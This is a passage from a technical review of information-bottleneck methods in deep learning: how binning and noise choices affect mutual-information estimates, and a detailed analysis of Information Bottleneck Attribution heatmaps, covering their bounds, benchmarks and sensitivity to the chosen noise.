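The quantity in square brackets is roughly the share of the dataset whose activations lie within about σ of those for input i. If the activations for all n inputs are far apart, this share is 1/n and the bound is log₂ n bits. If they all coincide, the share is 1 and the bound is zero. If they form k tight, well-separated groups of equal size, the bound is log₂ k bits. The bound depends on the activations only through the distances between them, measured in units of σ.

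Saxe and colleagues set σ² to 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is large for activations between −1 and 1. They also tried a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates the entropy of the activations from the distance between each point and its neighbours. It needs no explicit noise level, because independent noise of fixed size is supposed to shift the result by an unknown constant without changing the trend. All three methods showed compression for tanh and none for ReLU, so this difference doesn't depend on one estimator. But all three assume that a fixed distance means the same thing in every layer and at every epoch.

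Chelombiev and colleagues dropped that assumption in their density estimate too, and scaled the noise variance by the largest activation in each layer. As they describe it, this scaling only reduces the dependence on units, because doubling the activations doubles the variance but quadruples the squared distances. The results closely resembled those from their adaptive bins.

With these estimators, ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights behaved differently. Some compressed before they fitted the labels, some only fitted them, and in others the measured information in the hidden layers hardly changed. Averaged over 50 networks, these changes mostly cancelled out. Networks with several other unbounded activation functions, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average. So measured compression doesn't require saturation, and the averages in earlier studies may have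 hidden much of the variation between networks.

Chelombiev and colleagues also found that penalising large weights led ReLU networks to compress late in training, when networks without the penalty began to overfit. Because their bins adjust to the size of the activations, smaller activations alone can't explain this compression. However, across networks, only compression in the output layer was associated with better generalisation.

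The distance below which activations count as equal matters just as much in comparisons between networks. In a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, one team trained 20 networks to return the first of five binary digits and 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed digit for each input. They treated two activation vectors as identical if the vectors differed by less than 1e-5 per unit on average. For each pair of layers from two networks, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which gives 1 when each layer determines the other, and averaged over all pairs.

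With only 32 possible inputs and such a small tolerance, many layers will distinguish all of them, and any two layers that do so score 1 regardless of what they compute. The team noticed that a network didn't get its highest score when compared with itself. One member later described the measure as arbitrary. Another wrote that they could not separate evidence about their theory from the effects of set-up details, including the tolerance.

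### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with built-in noise, so the mutual information has a definite value, which they then estimate. Their method first passes every input through the network and records a layer's activations before that layer adds its own noise. It combines these points with the known noise to estimate the layer's total entropy. It then passes each input through many times to measure the spread caused by noise in earlier layers, and subtracts the average entropy of those results.

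Goldfeld and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples but grows exponentially with the number of units. For the small network from the original experiment, the bound guarantees an error of about one bit only with 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. The method is impractical for layers with hundreds of units.

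Their simplest example has one noisy tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. The weight starts at zero, so the four activations coincide. They move apart as the weight grows, and once they are far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise, the mutual information between input and output reaches 2 bits. Then the activations for the three inputs of the first class approach the lower limit of tanh one after another. The mutual information falls to 1.5 bits when two of them have merged and to about 0.81 bits when all three have.

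This sequence requires small noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in their example. With much larger noise, the three inputs of the first class are never distinguishable, so merging them loses no information. The information rises as the two classes separate and never falls. If the noise doesn't affect training, the weights and activations change in the same way in both cases, but only the small-noise case shows a compression phase.

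The full network behaved similarly. With noise of standard deviation 0.005, the information in each layer rose while its activations spread out, and it fell while they gathered into clusters, mostly of inputs from the same class. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise to 0.01, the activations still clustered, but compression was very mild.

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint that kept the weights from growing. Most units no longer saturated, tight clusters didn't form, and compression disappeared. The constrained network reached 98 percent test accuracy, compared with 97 percent for the unconstrained one, whose test loss had begun to rise while two of its layers were still compressing. This supports Saxe and colleagues' view that networks can generalise without compression. But Goldfeld and colleagues explain compression more generally, treating saturation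 as only one of several ways activations can cluster. They built a small leaky ReLU network, which never saturates but still compresses because it moves one class onto the part of the function where the slope is ten times smaller. A linear network also compressed when it projected inputs onto fewer dimensions and they formed clusters there.

### Clustering as the object of study

Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks were tracking how clustered the activations were. Binned entropy is high when activations spread across many bins and low when they gather in a few. In the noisy networks they studied, the binned entropy and the true mutual information had different values but rose and fell together.

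Clustering is a real property of the activations, since the distances between them exist whether or not anyone adds noise. Goldfeld and colleagues showed the clusters without bins by comparing distances between images of the same class with distances between images of different classes. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the two sets overlapped heavily in the pixels and in the first two layers. After one epoch, they had separated in the third and fourth layers.

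Clusters can also matter for what the network computes. The next layer forms weighted sums of the activations, so two inputs with nearly equal activations will get nearly equal sums unless the weights are very large. In the tanh example, this is a reason to prefer equal bins for the activation, which the next layer receives, over equal bins for the weighted sum. But a fixed bin width doesn't depend on the weights that follow, so rescaling a layer can still change its apparent clustering without changing any output.

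Expressing clustering in bits has further disadvantages. I(X;T) falls when inputs merge, whether or not they belong to the same class, so I(T;Y) is also needed to distinguish useful mergers from harmful ones. The binned estimate also fails to detect clusters in wide layers. In the MNIST network, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit, yet the binned entropy stayed near its maximum, log₂ 10,000 or 13.3 bits, in every layer throughout training, even in the third and fourth layers, where the two sets of distances had separated. Measuring distances directly is probably a better way to study the clusters, because the information estimate requires a choice of scale and misses the clusters in networks of realistic width.

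### Networks with a limited set of activation values

The remaining way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to study networks whose activations can take only a few values. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks with 8-bit activations, so each unit's output was rounded to one of 256 levels before it passed to the next layer. They admit that this only moves the rounding from the analysis into the network, but the move matters because later layers then receive only the rounded values, whereas bins that exist only in the analysis discard details that the network can still use.

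On the original 4,096 inputs, Lorenzen and colleagues found a fitting phase in both tanh and ReLU networks. The output layer compressed in both, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. Binning therefore does not fully explain the original finding, but the finding is not general either. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped to resolve the controversy and did not.

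Networks with 4-bit activations gave information planes much like those from ordinary binning, but with a more visible loss of information between layers. They also fitted the data less well, so ordinary networks seem to use differences between activations that are too small for coarse bins to distinguish. For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues had to include a layer of only two units before I(X;T) changed noticeably during training, and the network's accuracy then peaked at around 90 percent. Wider networks exceeded 95 percent, but nearly all their layers had the maximum information even with 8-bit activations.

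Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, question how exact such analyses are. Their networks have hidden units that output only 0 or 1, and they estimate entropy by counting how often each activation pattern occurs. A layer of d units has 2^d possible patterns, and the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows almost with the square of that number. They estimate that about 800 samples suffice for seven binary units and 10,000 for ten. When a layer has too many units for the number of samples, most samples produce a unique pattern, and the estimate approaches log₂ N for N samples, whatever the true entropy is. In a test with 1,000 samples of random binary digits, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at around seven or eight digits and levelled off near 10 bits.

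By this standard, a layer of eight 8-bit units would need about 10³⁵ samples. The criticism applies to the MNIST results of Lorenzen and colleagues if the aim is to learn about handwritten digits in general. If X is a random choice among the images in the dataset, their calculation is exact, but it describes only those images. The criticism does not affect their results on the artificial task, because they used all 4,096 inputs, which make up the whole distribution.

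Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets: the original artificial task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Almost all the layers they analysed had at most ten units. A large majority of the experiments showed compression, with the information at the end of training at least 25 percent below its peak. In one MNIST network, the information ended slightly above log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that the layer was producing about ten patterns, one for each digit.

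In the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plot for binary networks, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, whereas studies that bin continuous activations usually find an initial rise. They suggest that the starting weights explain the difference. Small random weights produce many different patterns in a binary network, but in an ordinary network they produce activations close to zero, which fall into few bins. If so, the early rise in I(X;T) in those studies is also partly an effect of the binning.

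Compression had no consistent relation to accuracy on held-out data. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the penalty on large weights and computed the rank correlation between final information and accuracy for 19 combinations of dataset, design and layer. Twelve of the correlations were significantly positive, meaning that less information went with lower accuracy. Four were significantly negative, and three were not significant. They ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Two of the positive correlations come from layers wider than Nothnagel and Geiger consider reliable, but the relation is still inconsistent without them.

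They offer a plausible reason for the mixture. A layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant details, or because a heavily penalised network fails to learn the task and discards relevant ones too. The total number of bits is the same either way. Some paths in the plane were more informative about the network. In a FashionMNIST network, the information in the last hidden layer rose until it nearly matched that in the previous layer. When a layer has the same entropy as the layer it is computed from, each pattern in one must correspond to exactly one pattern in the other, so the later layer may do little more than relabel the earlier one's patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger note that confirming this would require looking at the activations.

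Their restriction to ten units is a serious limit, since most networks in use have far wider layers. They expect better estimators to work for slightly wider layers, but not for those of contemporary networks with the usual datasets.

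## Scoring image regions by replacing activations with noise

Estimates of a whole layer's information become unreliable beyond about ten units, and the layers of an image classifier have hundreds of thousands. Schulz and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the information. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), replaces as much of a trained classifier's hidden layer as possible with noise while preserving its classification of a single photograph. Each region's score is an upper bound on the information that remains there. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) groups IBA with methods that add a bottleneck to a trained network, rather than those that build one in during training.

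### From a photograph to a heatmap

The analyst first chooses a layer. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, and each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position in the photograph. Schulz and colleagues used two standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and chose a layer in each with 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, so the number of activations, k, is about 400,000. Layers closer to the output have coarser grids and give blurrier heatmaps.

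The method next runs many photographs through the network and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation. The accompanying software library, IBA, uses about 10,000 images by default and sets a minimum of 0.01 for σ. The score is based on distances in units of σ, so it would otherwise become very large for an activation that hardly varies.

The method then replaces each activation R in the layer with

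Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with that activation's own μ and σ. The mask λ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each activation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. Suppose an activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and equals 4 for this photograph. With λ = 0.5, the next layer receives a random number with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5.

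The formula shrinks the signal as it adds noise because the later layers learned to work with activations of a certain size. Complete replacement preserves the usual mean and variance, but partial replacement doesn't preserve both exactly. For example, if λ were 0.5 for every photograph, Z would have only half the variance of R.

The method adjusts λ to minimise

L = L_CE + β·L_I

while the network's own weights stay fixed. L_CE is the classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the chosen class when the noise is present. L_I is the information term, the sum of the scores of all activations. This is the bottleneck objective with its sign reversed, except that a low classification loss stands in for high information about Y. Schulz and colleagues set β to 10/k, so the penalty is ten times the average score per activation.

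The method computes λ as the sigmoid of an unrestricted number α, which keeps λ between 0 and 1. Every α starts at 5, which makes λ about 0.993 and leaves the network almost undisturbed. Adam, a standard optimiser, then adjusts the α values over 10 steps at a learning rate of 1. Each step uses 10 copies of the photograph with different noise, so one heatmap requires 100 runs of the network.

The mask also needs smoothing. Some layers skip positions as they shrink the grid, so optimising the mask without smoothing gives it a grid pattern. Schulz and colleagues blur the mask at every step with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is one grid cell.

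After the last step, they add up the channel scores at each position and resize the resulting 28 × 28 map to the photograph's size. In one example, monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

Later work has kept much of this procedure. *TIB* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *TIB* also uses 10 Adam steps, but with 5 copies and a learning rate of 0.01.

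The weight β controls how much of the layer is replaced with noise. ResNet-50 classified 76.0 percent of test images correctly without the bottleneck. With a mask fitted to each image, accuracy was 98.4 percent at β = 10/k and 42.7 percent at β = 100/k. Accuracy can improve at the lower value because the mask is fitted using the correct label and can remove features that favour other classes, which Schulz and colleagues call negative evidence. The mask can therefore change the network's answer, so for an image that ResNet-50 originally got wrong, the heatmap may explain a correct answer that the network gives only when the noise is present.

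Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network, the Readout Bottleneck, to predict the mask. The classifier first processes the image without noise, and the method collects activations from several depths and resizes them to a common grid. Three small layers combine these activations at each position and output a λ for each activation. The classifier then processes the image again with the predicted noise. Training uses the same loss over the whole ImageNet training set, and a new image needs no separate optimisation.

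The readout network never receives the label of the image it explains, and accuracy at β = 10/k fell to 66.0 percent instead of rising. The project page for IBA recommends fitting the mask to each image, because this performed better and needs only the mean and variance of the activations.

### An upper bound on the information

The exact information that the noisy layer carries about the original activations is

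I(R;Z) = average over R of KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) )

P(Z|R) is easy to compute because the analyst chose the noise. P(Z) is the distribution of the noisy layer over all photographs, and computing it would require integrating over every possible set of 400,000 activations. Schulz and colleagues replace P(Z) with a reference distribution Q, in which the activations are independent and each is normally distributed with its own recorded μ and σ.

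The cost of this replacement follows from splitting a logarithm:

log [P(Z|R) / P(Z)] = log [P(Z|R) / Q(Z)] − log [P(Z) / Q(Z)]

Averaging both sides over R and Z gives

I(R;Z) = average KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) )

The first term on the right is L_I. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so L_I is at least as large as I(R;Z). Schulz and colleagues print the two distributions in the second term in the opposite order, but this slip doesn't affect the inequality. *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Demir, Irmakci and colleagues, 2021) gives the order derived here.

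The bound is loose to the extent that Q differs from P(Z). For a single normally distributed activation with λ = 0.5 for every photograph, signal and noise have equal variance, so the exact information is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. L_I is about 0.64 bits, because Q has twice the variance of Z.

Correlated activations can make the difference much larger. Suppose 100 activations always share the same value, and each gets its own independent noise at λ = 0.5. The result is 100 noisy readings of one number, which together carry ½ log₂(101) = 3.33 bits. L_I is 64 bits, because it is calculated as if each reading were new information. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer respond to overlapping patches of the image, so real layers probably contain a lot of this duplication. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption generally won't hold, and point out that this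 can only make L_I too high.

L_I measures information about the layer's activations, much of which may be irrelevant to the class, and it may count the same information many times. A heatmap value of 3 bits at a pixel therefore does not mean that the pixel supplies 3 bits of information about the class. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits, and four such pixels would add up to 12.

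The bound also seems to get worse closer to the input. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the bottleneck in VGG-16 from the layer that Schulz and colleagues used towards the first layer. In their example image, a broom faded from the heatmap and the scores spread more evenly. They attribute this to the normal reference distribution, which they consider reasonable only for deep layers. The analyst therefore has to choose between a finer grid and a tighter bound.

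Zhang and colleagues' alternative, InputIBA, first fits a mask in a deep layer, then searches for noisy pixels that produce similar activations there. It uses the distribution of these pixels as the reference for a second mask, applied to the input pixels. The resulting heatmap has the full resolution of the photograph but takes 24 seconds to compute on a high-end graphics card.

### The score of one activation

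Because Q treats the activations as independent, L_I is a sum with one term per activation. Each term is the KL divergence between two normal distributions, which has a simple formula. For means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / (2s₂²) − ½

in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, equal to about 1.44 bits. Given the activation R, Z has mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The reference distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let z be the distance of R from its mean in standard deviations, z = (R − μ)/σ. The two means then differ by λzσ, and σ cancels:

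score = −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² − 1)/2 + λ²z²/2

The cancellation depends on the noise having the same standard deviation as the activation, and different noise would give a different score. The table converts the results to bits.

| λ | Bits at z = 0 | Bits at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.9933 (the starting value) | 6.50 | 9.35 |
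| 0.999 | 9.24 | 12.12 |

The activation in the earlier example, with value 4, mean 2 and standard deviation 1, has z = 2 and scores 1.18 bits at λ = 0.5. At its mean, it would have scored 0.46 bits with the same mask. A high score can therefore mean that the mask kept most of an activation, that the activation was unusual for the dataset, or both. Some applications display only the mask. Demir and colleagues, for instance, resize it to match the image and use it as the heatmap, which therefore does not show how unusual an activation was.

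The score has no upper limit. Near λ = 1, each tenfold reduction in 1 − λ adds about 3.3 bits, and at λ = 1 the score is infinite, like the information in a continuous network without noise. The highest scores therefore depend partly on where the optimisation starts and when it stops. With α = 5, an activation at its mean starts at 6.5 bits whatever its role, and the optimisation has only 10 steps to lower that figure.

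The formula also shows that the bound holds only on average. In the one-activation example with λ = 0.5 for every photograph, the exact mutual information is 0.5 bits, averaged over all photographs. A photograph with z = 2 contributes 1.58 bits to this average, more than its score of 1.18, while one with z = 0 contributes 0.14 bits, less than its score of 0.46. Schulz and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on the information that each region provides, but the derivation supports this only for the average over many images, and a heatmap describes a single image.

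### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other attribution methods. Of these ten, Guided Grad-CAM performed best overall. It combines Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer, with Guided Backpropagation, which sends a modified gradient back to the pixels and tends to highlight edges.

One test uses 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the box that people drew around the object covers less than a third of the picture. If the box contains n pixels, the result is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it.

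A second test, called degradation, divides the image into tiles and replaces them one at a time with a constant value. The probability of the class should fall faster when the highest-scoring tiles are replaced first than when the lowest-scoring tiles are. Plotting the probability for each order gives two curves, and the test result is the area between them. Using both orders helps because networks can be sensitive to small disturbances, so replacing a tile may change the output even if the tile contained nothing meaningful.

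The table gives the results for some of the methods, with tiles of 14 × 14 pixels for degradation. Higher numbers are better.

| Method | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, mask fitted per image (β = 10/k) | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| IBA, readout (β = 10/k) | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
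| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The degradation results may overstate IBA's performance relative to other methods, because Schulz and colleagues chose its settings, including β, the learning rate and the amount of smoothing, by searching for the values that did best on degradation. For nearly all the other methods, they used the settings suggested in the original papers. IBA's lead over Guided Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is only 0.009 with these tiles, and on ResNet-50 it is slightly behind, so the search could account for any advantage. However, results for β = 1/k and β = 10/k were almost identical, which suggests that IBA does not need a precise value of β to do well here.

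The advantage on bounding boxes is much larger. IBA scored 0.620 on ResNet-50, against 0.468 for the best rival, and 0.593 on VGG-16, against 0.441. The best rival on VGG-16 was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance back from the output layer by layer. The search for settings did not optimize for this measure, and even β = 100/k, which ruined the classification of most images, scored 0.574 on ResNet-50 and 0.568 on VGG-16.

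However, the ranking depends on the measure used. Schulz and colleagues considered dividing the total score inside the box by the total in the whole image. They rejected this because a few extreme pixels could dominate the sum, which made plain gradients rank best on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues objected that the measure Schulz and colleagues adopted depends only on the order of the pixels and not on how much score falls outside the box. Their own measure averages over many thresholds. On 1,000 images, IBA scored 0.356 on it, below Guided Backpropagation at 0.421 and InputIBA at 0.476. Zhang and colleagues were promoting InputIBA, their own method, but they reasonably attribute IBA's lower score to its heatmaps, which are enlarged from a coarse grid and spill over the edges of objects.

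A box also shows where a person sees the object, but the network may rely on something else. Schulz and colleagues mention a locomotive that a network might recognise by its tracks. A heatmap of the tracks would then be correct but fail the test. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, call the assumption that networks use the same features as people "crude". IBA's large lead on this test is therefore better evidence that it locates objects than that it explains decisions.

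Sensitivity-n depends less on human judgement. It blanks out n randomly chosen pixels and measures how well their total score correlates with the drop in the network's output for the class. The correlation is computed over 100 random choices of pixels and averaged over 1,000 images. With pixels blanked out in 8 × 8 tiles, Schulz and colleagues found that IBA had the highest correlation on both networks once n exceeded about 2,000. For small n, occlusion with tiles of the same size did best by construction, because it scores a tile by the drop in output when that tile is missing.

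Schulz and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after on 200 images. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Randomising the last layer alone lowered the average similarity of IBA's heatmaps by around 0.4, on a scale where identical images score 1. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps stayed similar even after much of the network was randomised, which is a good reason not to put much weight on its higher score in Zhang and colleagues' box test.

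Blanking out pixels produces images unlike any the network saw in training, so its output may drop partly because the image is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by retraining networks on altered versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. When they removed the pixels scored highest by Guided Backpropagation or by Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image, accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell much sooner with IBA, so the pixels it scored highly contained information that the remaining pixels could not easily replace. Grad-CAM, which uses no noise or optimisation, did slightly better than IBA.

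### The guarantee for regions that score zero

Schulz and colleagues claim that IBA, unlike other attribution methods, guarantees that if L_I is zero for an area, "information from this area is not necessary for the network's prediction". They then qualify this: "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added."

The guarantee follows from the formula for a single activation. Whatever the value of z, the score increases as λ rises from 0, so it is zero only at λ = 0. There, the activation is entirely noise, so no information about its original value reaches the later layers. If the network still produces the right class, it does so without that information. This argument works for a single image and doesn't need the upper bound.

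The guarantee holds only if the network still classifies the image correctly with the mask applied. At β = 100/k, ResNet-50 misclassified the image under most of the fitted masks, and a zero score in such a mask does not show that the area was unnecessary. An analyst who relies on the guarantee should check the network's output with the final mask applied.

The wording is looser elsewhere in the paper. The introduction says that "areas with zero bits of information are not used", which contradicts the qualification, because the original network runs without noise and may well use those areas. The abstract extends the guarantee to regions that score "close to zero". Scores are never exactly zero in practice, because a sigmoid never reaches 0. If the gradient keeps the same direction, 10 Adam steps take α from 5 to roughly −5. At that value λ is about 0.007, and the score of an activation at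 its mean is below 0.0001 bits. The difference from zero hardly matters for one activation, but the strict argument no longer applies.

The guarantee is also limited to positions in a hidden layer, while the heatmap covers a photograph. Each position responds to a patch of pixels that overlaps its neighbours' patches, so noise at one position can leave information about the same pixels intact at the positions next to it. Resizing the grid to the photograph ignores this overlap, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as only an approximation to the information in the pixels.

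The qualification matters most when people act on the heatmap. Demir and colleagues applied IBA to a classifier that detects Covid-19 in lung scans with 74 percent accuracy, and they repeat the guarantee without the qualification. Four physicians compared IBA's heatmaps with Grad-CAM's on 30 scans and preferred IBA's in most cases. But Demir and colleagues also found that IBA tends to underestimate the region that contributes to the diagnosis, and they attribute this to the way it minimises information. Schulz and colleagues similarly warn that when a photograph contains several objects of the same class, the mask may discard some of the evidence because the rest is enough. When the classifier runs without noise, it may therefore use a lesion that IBA scored zero.

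## How the chosen noise changes the score

To produce a heatmap, IBA requires a noise distribution for every activation, a reference distribution, a layer, a value of β and an amount of smoothing. Neither the photograph nor the classifier determines any of these. Schulz and colleagues had good reasons for some of their choices, but other choices would have given the same activation a different number of bits. The uncited numerical examples below are original calculations from the score formula in the previous section.

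### The scale, mean and shape of the noise

The activation from the earlier example (mean 2, standard deviation 1, value 4) scores 4.94 bits at λ = 0.9 when the noise and the reference match its mean and standard deviation. If both are twice as wide, the value is only one noise standard deviation from the mean, and the score at the same λ falls to 3.19 bits. If both are half as wide, the score rises to 11.96 bits. An activation exactly at its mean scores 2.61 bits in all three cases, so the noise scale mainly affects how much higher unusual activations score than ordinary ones.

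In practice the optimiser would not keep λ at 0.9, because wider noise obscures more of the activation at the same λ. Suppose it raised λ to about 0.947, which restores the original signal-to-noise ratio. The noisy activation would then carry the same amount of information as before, but its score would be 4.18 bits instead of 4.94. Refitting the mask therefore doesn't stop the score from depending on the scale of the noise.

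Widening the noise without widening the reference is worse, because it breaks the guarantee about regions that score zero. If the noise is twice as wide and the reference is unchanged, an activation scores 1.16 bits at λ = 0, even though none of it remains. An activation at its mean scores zero at λ = 0.5, when half of it still gets through. The noise and the reference therefore have to match at λ = 0.

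The choice of mean affects which activations count as informative. The table compares centring both the noise and the reference on the activation's mean, as in IBA, with centring both on zero. The standard deviation is again 1 and λ = 0.9.

| Activation (mean 2) | Bits with noise centred on 2 | Bits with noise centred on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 4.94 | 11.96 |

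A silent unit scores higher than an average one in the middle column and lower in the last. Both orders are correct because the score measures how far the activation is from its usual value when the noise is centred on the mean, and how large the activation is when the noise is centred on zero.

The noise is normal partly for convenience, because the divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula. Schulz and colleagues also cite earlier work that found roughly normal activations after linear and convolutional layers. But each block of ResNet-50 ends in a ReLU, so its output is never negative. If an activation is the positive part of a standard normal variable, normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation is negative about a quarter of the time. The next layer never receives negative values in ordinary use.

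The following table keeps the mean and standard deviation fixed and changes only the shape of both the noise and the reference. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and the uniform distribution is flat with hard limits.

| Shape (λ = 0.9) | Bits at z = 0 | Bits at z = 2 | Bits at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.61 | 4.94 | 11.96 |
| Laplace | 2.02 | 5.55 | 9.22 |
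| Uniform | 3.32 | infinite | infinite |

The infinite scores arise because the uniform reference stops 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. If any part of an activation beyond that limit gets through, the noisy value sometimes falls where the reference has probability zero. This makes uniform noise impractical, but the Laplace distribution is a usable alternative, and it changes the score of a very unusual activation by almost 3 bits.

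### What matching the variance achieves

Matched noise removes the dependence on w in the earlier two-layer example. More generally, shifting or rescaling a single activation does not change the score if the next layer undoes it. Matched noise therefore improves on the fixed noise used in many studies of whole layers, and it allows comparisons between activations of very different typical size.

Matching the noise to the activations also keeps each activation in its usual range, even when the mask replaces it completely with noise. A fall in the class probability is then more likely to come from the missing information than from an unusual input to the next layer. Setting an activation to zero doesn't have this advantage if the activation is rarely near zero.

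The bound is also fairly tight for individual activations. If the activations are normally distributed and the mask is the same for every photograph, the gap is widest at λ = 0.5, where the bound is 0.64 bits and the exact value is 0.50. At λ = 0.9, the bound is 3.19 bits and the exact value is 3.18. If the noise and the reference distribution were both twice as wide, and λ were raised to keep the exact information at 3.18 bits, the bound would be 3.69.

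The analyst still has to decide which images to use when computing the mean and standard deviation. An activation of 4 may be unusual among ImageNet photographs in general but ordinary among photographs of dogs. If the mean among dogs is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, z falls from 2 to 1 and the score at λ = 0.9 falls from 4.94 to 3.19 bits, although the photograph and the network are the same.

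### Activations that vary together

Matching the noise to each activation's variance does not account for correlations between activations. If two normally distributed activations each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then with independent matched noise and λ = 0.5 for both, the noisy pair carries 0.84 bits of information about the original pair.

The same layer can also be described by the sum and the difference of the two activations, each divided by √2. Switching to this description is a rotation, which the next layer's weights can undo, so the network gives the same output for every photograph. The sum has variance 1.9, the difference has variance 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Noise matched to these variances leaves 0.5 bits of information about each, or 1.00 in total.

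| Bits at λ = 0.5 | Noise matched to the original pair | Noise matched to the rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact information about the sum | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Exact information about the difference | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Exact total | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The rotation changes the total much less than it changes which information survives. Noise matched to the original pair has ten times the variance of the difference and obscures it. After the rotation, the noise on the difference is only as large as the difference itself. If the classifier relied on which of two similar detectors responded more strongly, the optimiser would have to keep λ high for both original activations, but it could discard the rotated sum. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore get different heatmaps.

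None of this changes the average score, which for normal activations depends only on λ. The discrepancy also grows with the number of activations. For 100 activations with pairwise correlations of 0.999, the exact information is 3.4 bits if the noise is matched in the original coordinates and 50 bits if it is matched after rotating to uncorrelated ones. The bound is 64 bits in both cases, so how far it exceeds the exact value depends on the coordinates.

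An analyst could instead give the noise the same correlations as the activations. With one λ for the whole layer, the exact information would then be the same in all linear coordinate systems. It would still depend on the coordinate system if each activation had its own λ. However, a layer of 400,000 activations has about 80 billion pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate reliably from the 10,000 or so images that the IBA library uses by default. This noise would also give faint variations as much weight as strong ones, so with a single λ the 100 near-copies would carry 50 bits in every coordinate system.

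Using a network's individual units as coordinates has some justification. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a rotation just before a ReLU changes what the network computes. This argument is weaker where the next operation mixes all the units through learned weights, as in the example.

### Layer, β and smoothing

The other choices affect which mask the optimisation finds. Schulz and colleagues wanted to place the bottleneck at a layer that still kept local information. Moving the bottleneck changes which activations receive noise, how they are correlated and how well the normal reference distribution fits them. A difference between heatmaps from two layers is therefore hard to attribute to the network alone.

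The weight β changes the number of bits even when it hardly affects how well the heatmap performs. On ResNet-50, the average score per activation fell from 0.248 at β = 1/k to 0.098 at 10/k and 0.019 at 100/k. The first two settings did about equally well in the degradation test, although their scores differed by a factor of 2.5. At 1000/k and above, the mask discarded everything and the heatmap became uniform.

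This weakens the claim that measuring attribution in bits gives the scores an absolute frame of reference. Schulz and colleagues hope that the scores will allow quantitative comparisons between models, inputs and regions. Such comparisons require at least the same β, but β = 10/k depends on the size of the layer. The order of regions within one heatmap is probably more reliable than the number of bits assigned to each.

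Smoothing limits which patterns of noise the method can produce. Schulz and colleagues also tried blurs half and twice as wide as the one they chose. They point out that blurring the mask during optimisation differs from blurring the finished heatmap, because it also averages the gradients of neighbouring cells.

Because of the blur, the mask can preserve a small but decisive mark only by letting through much of its surroundings, which then receive a score as well. If the mask before blurring is 1 at a single position and 0 everywhere else, λ at that position is only about 0.16 afterwards. A 3 × 3 block of ones raises λ at its centre to about 0.8, and it takes a 5 × 5 block to bring it close to 1. On a 28 × 28 grid over a photograph 224 pixels wide, that block spans 40 pixels.

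### Replacing the assumed reference distribution

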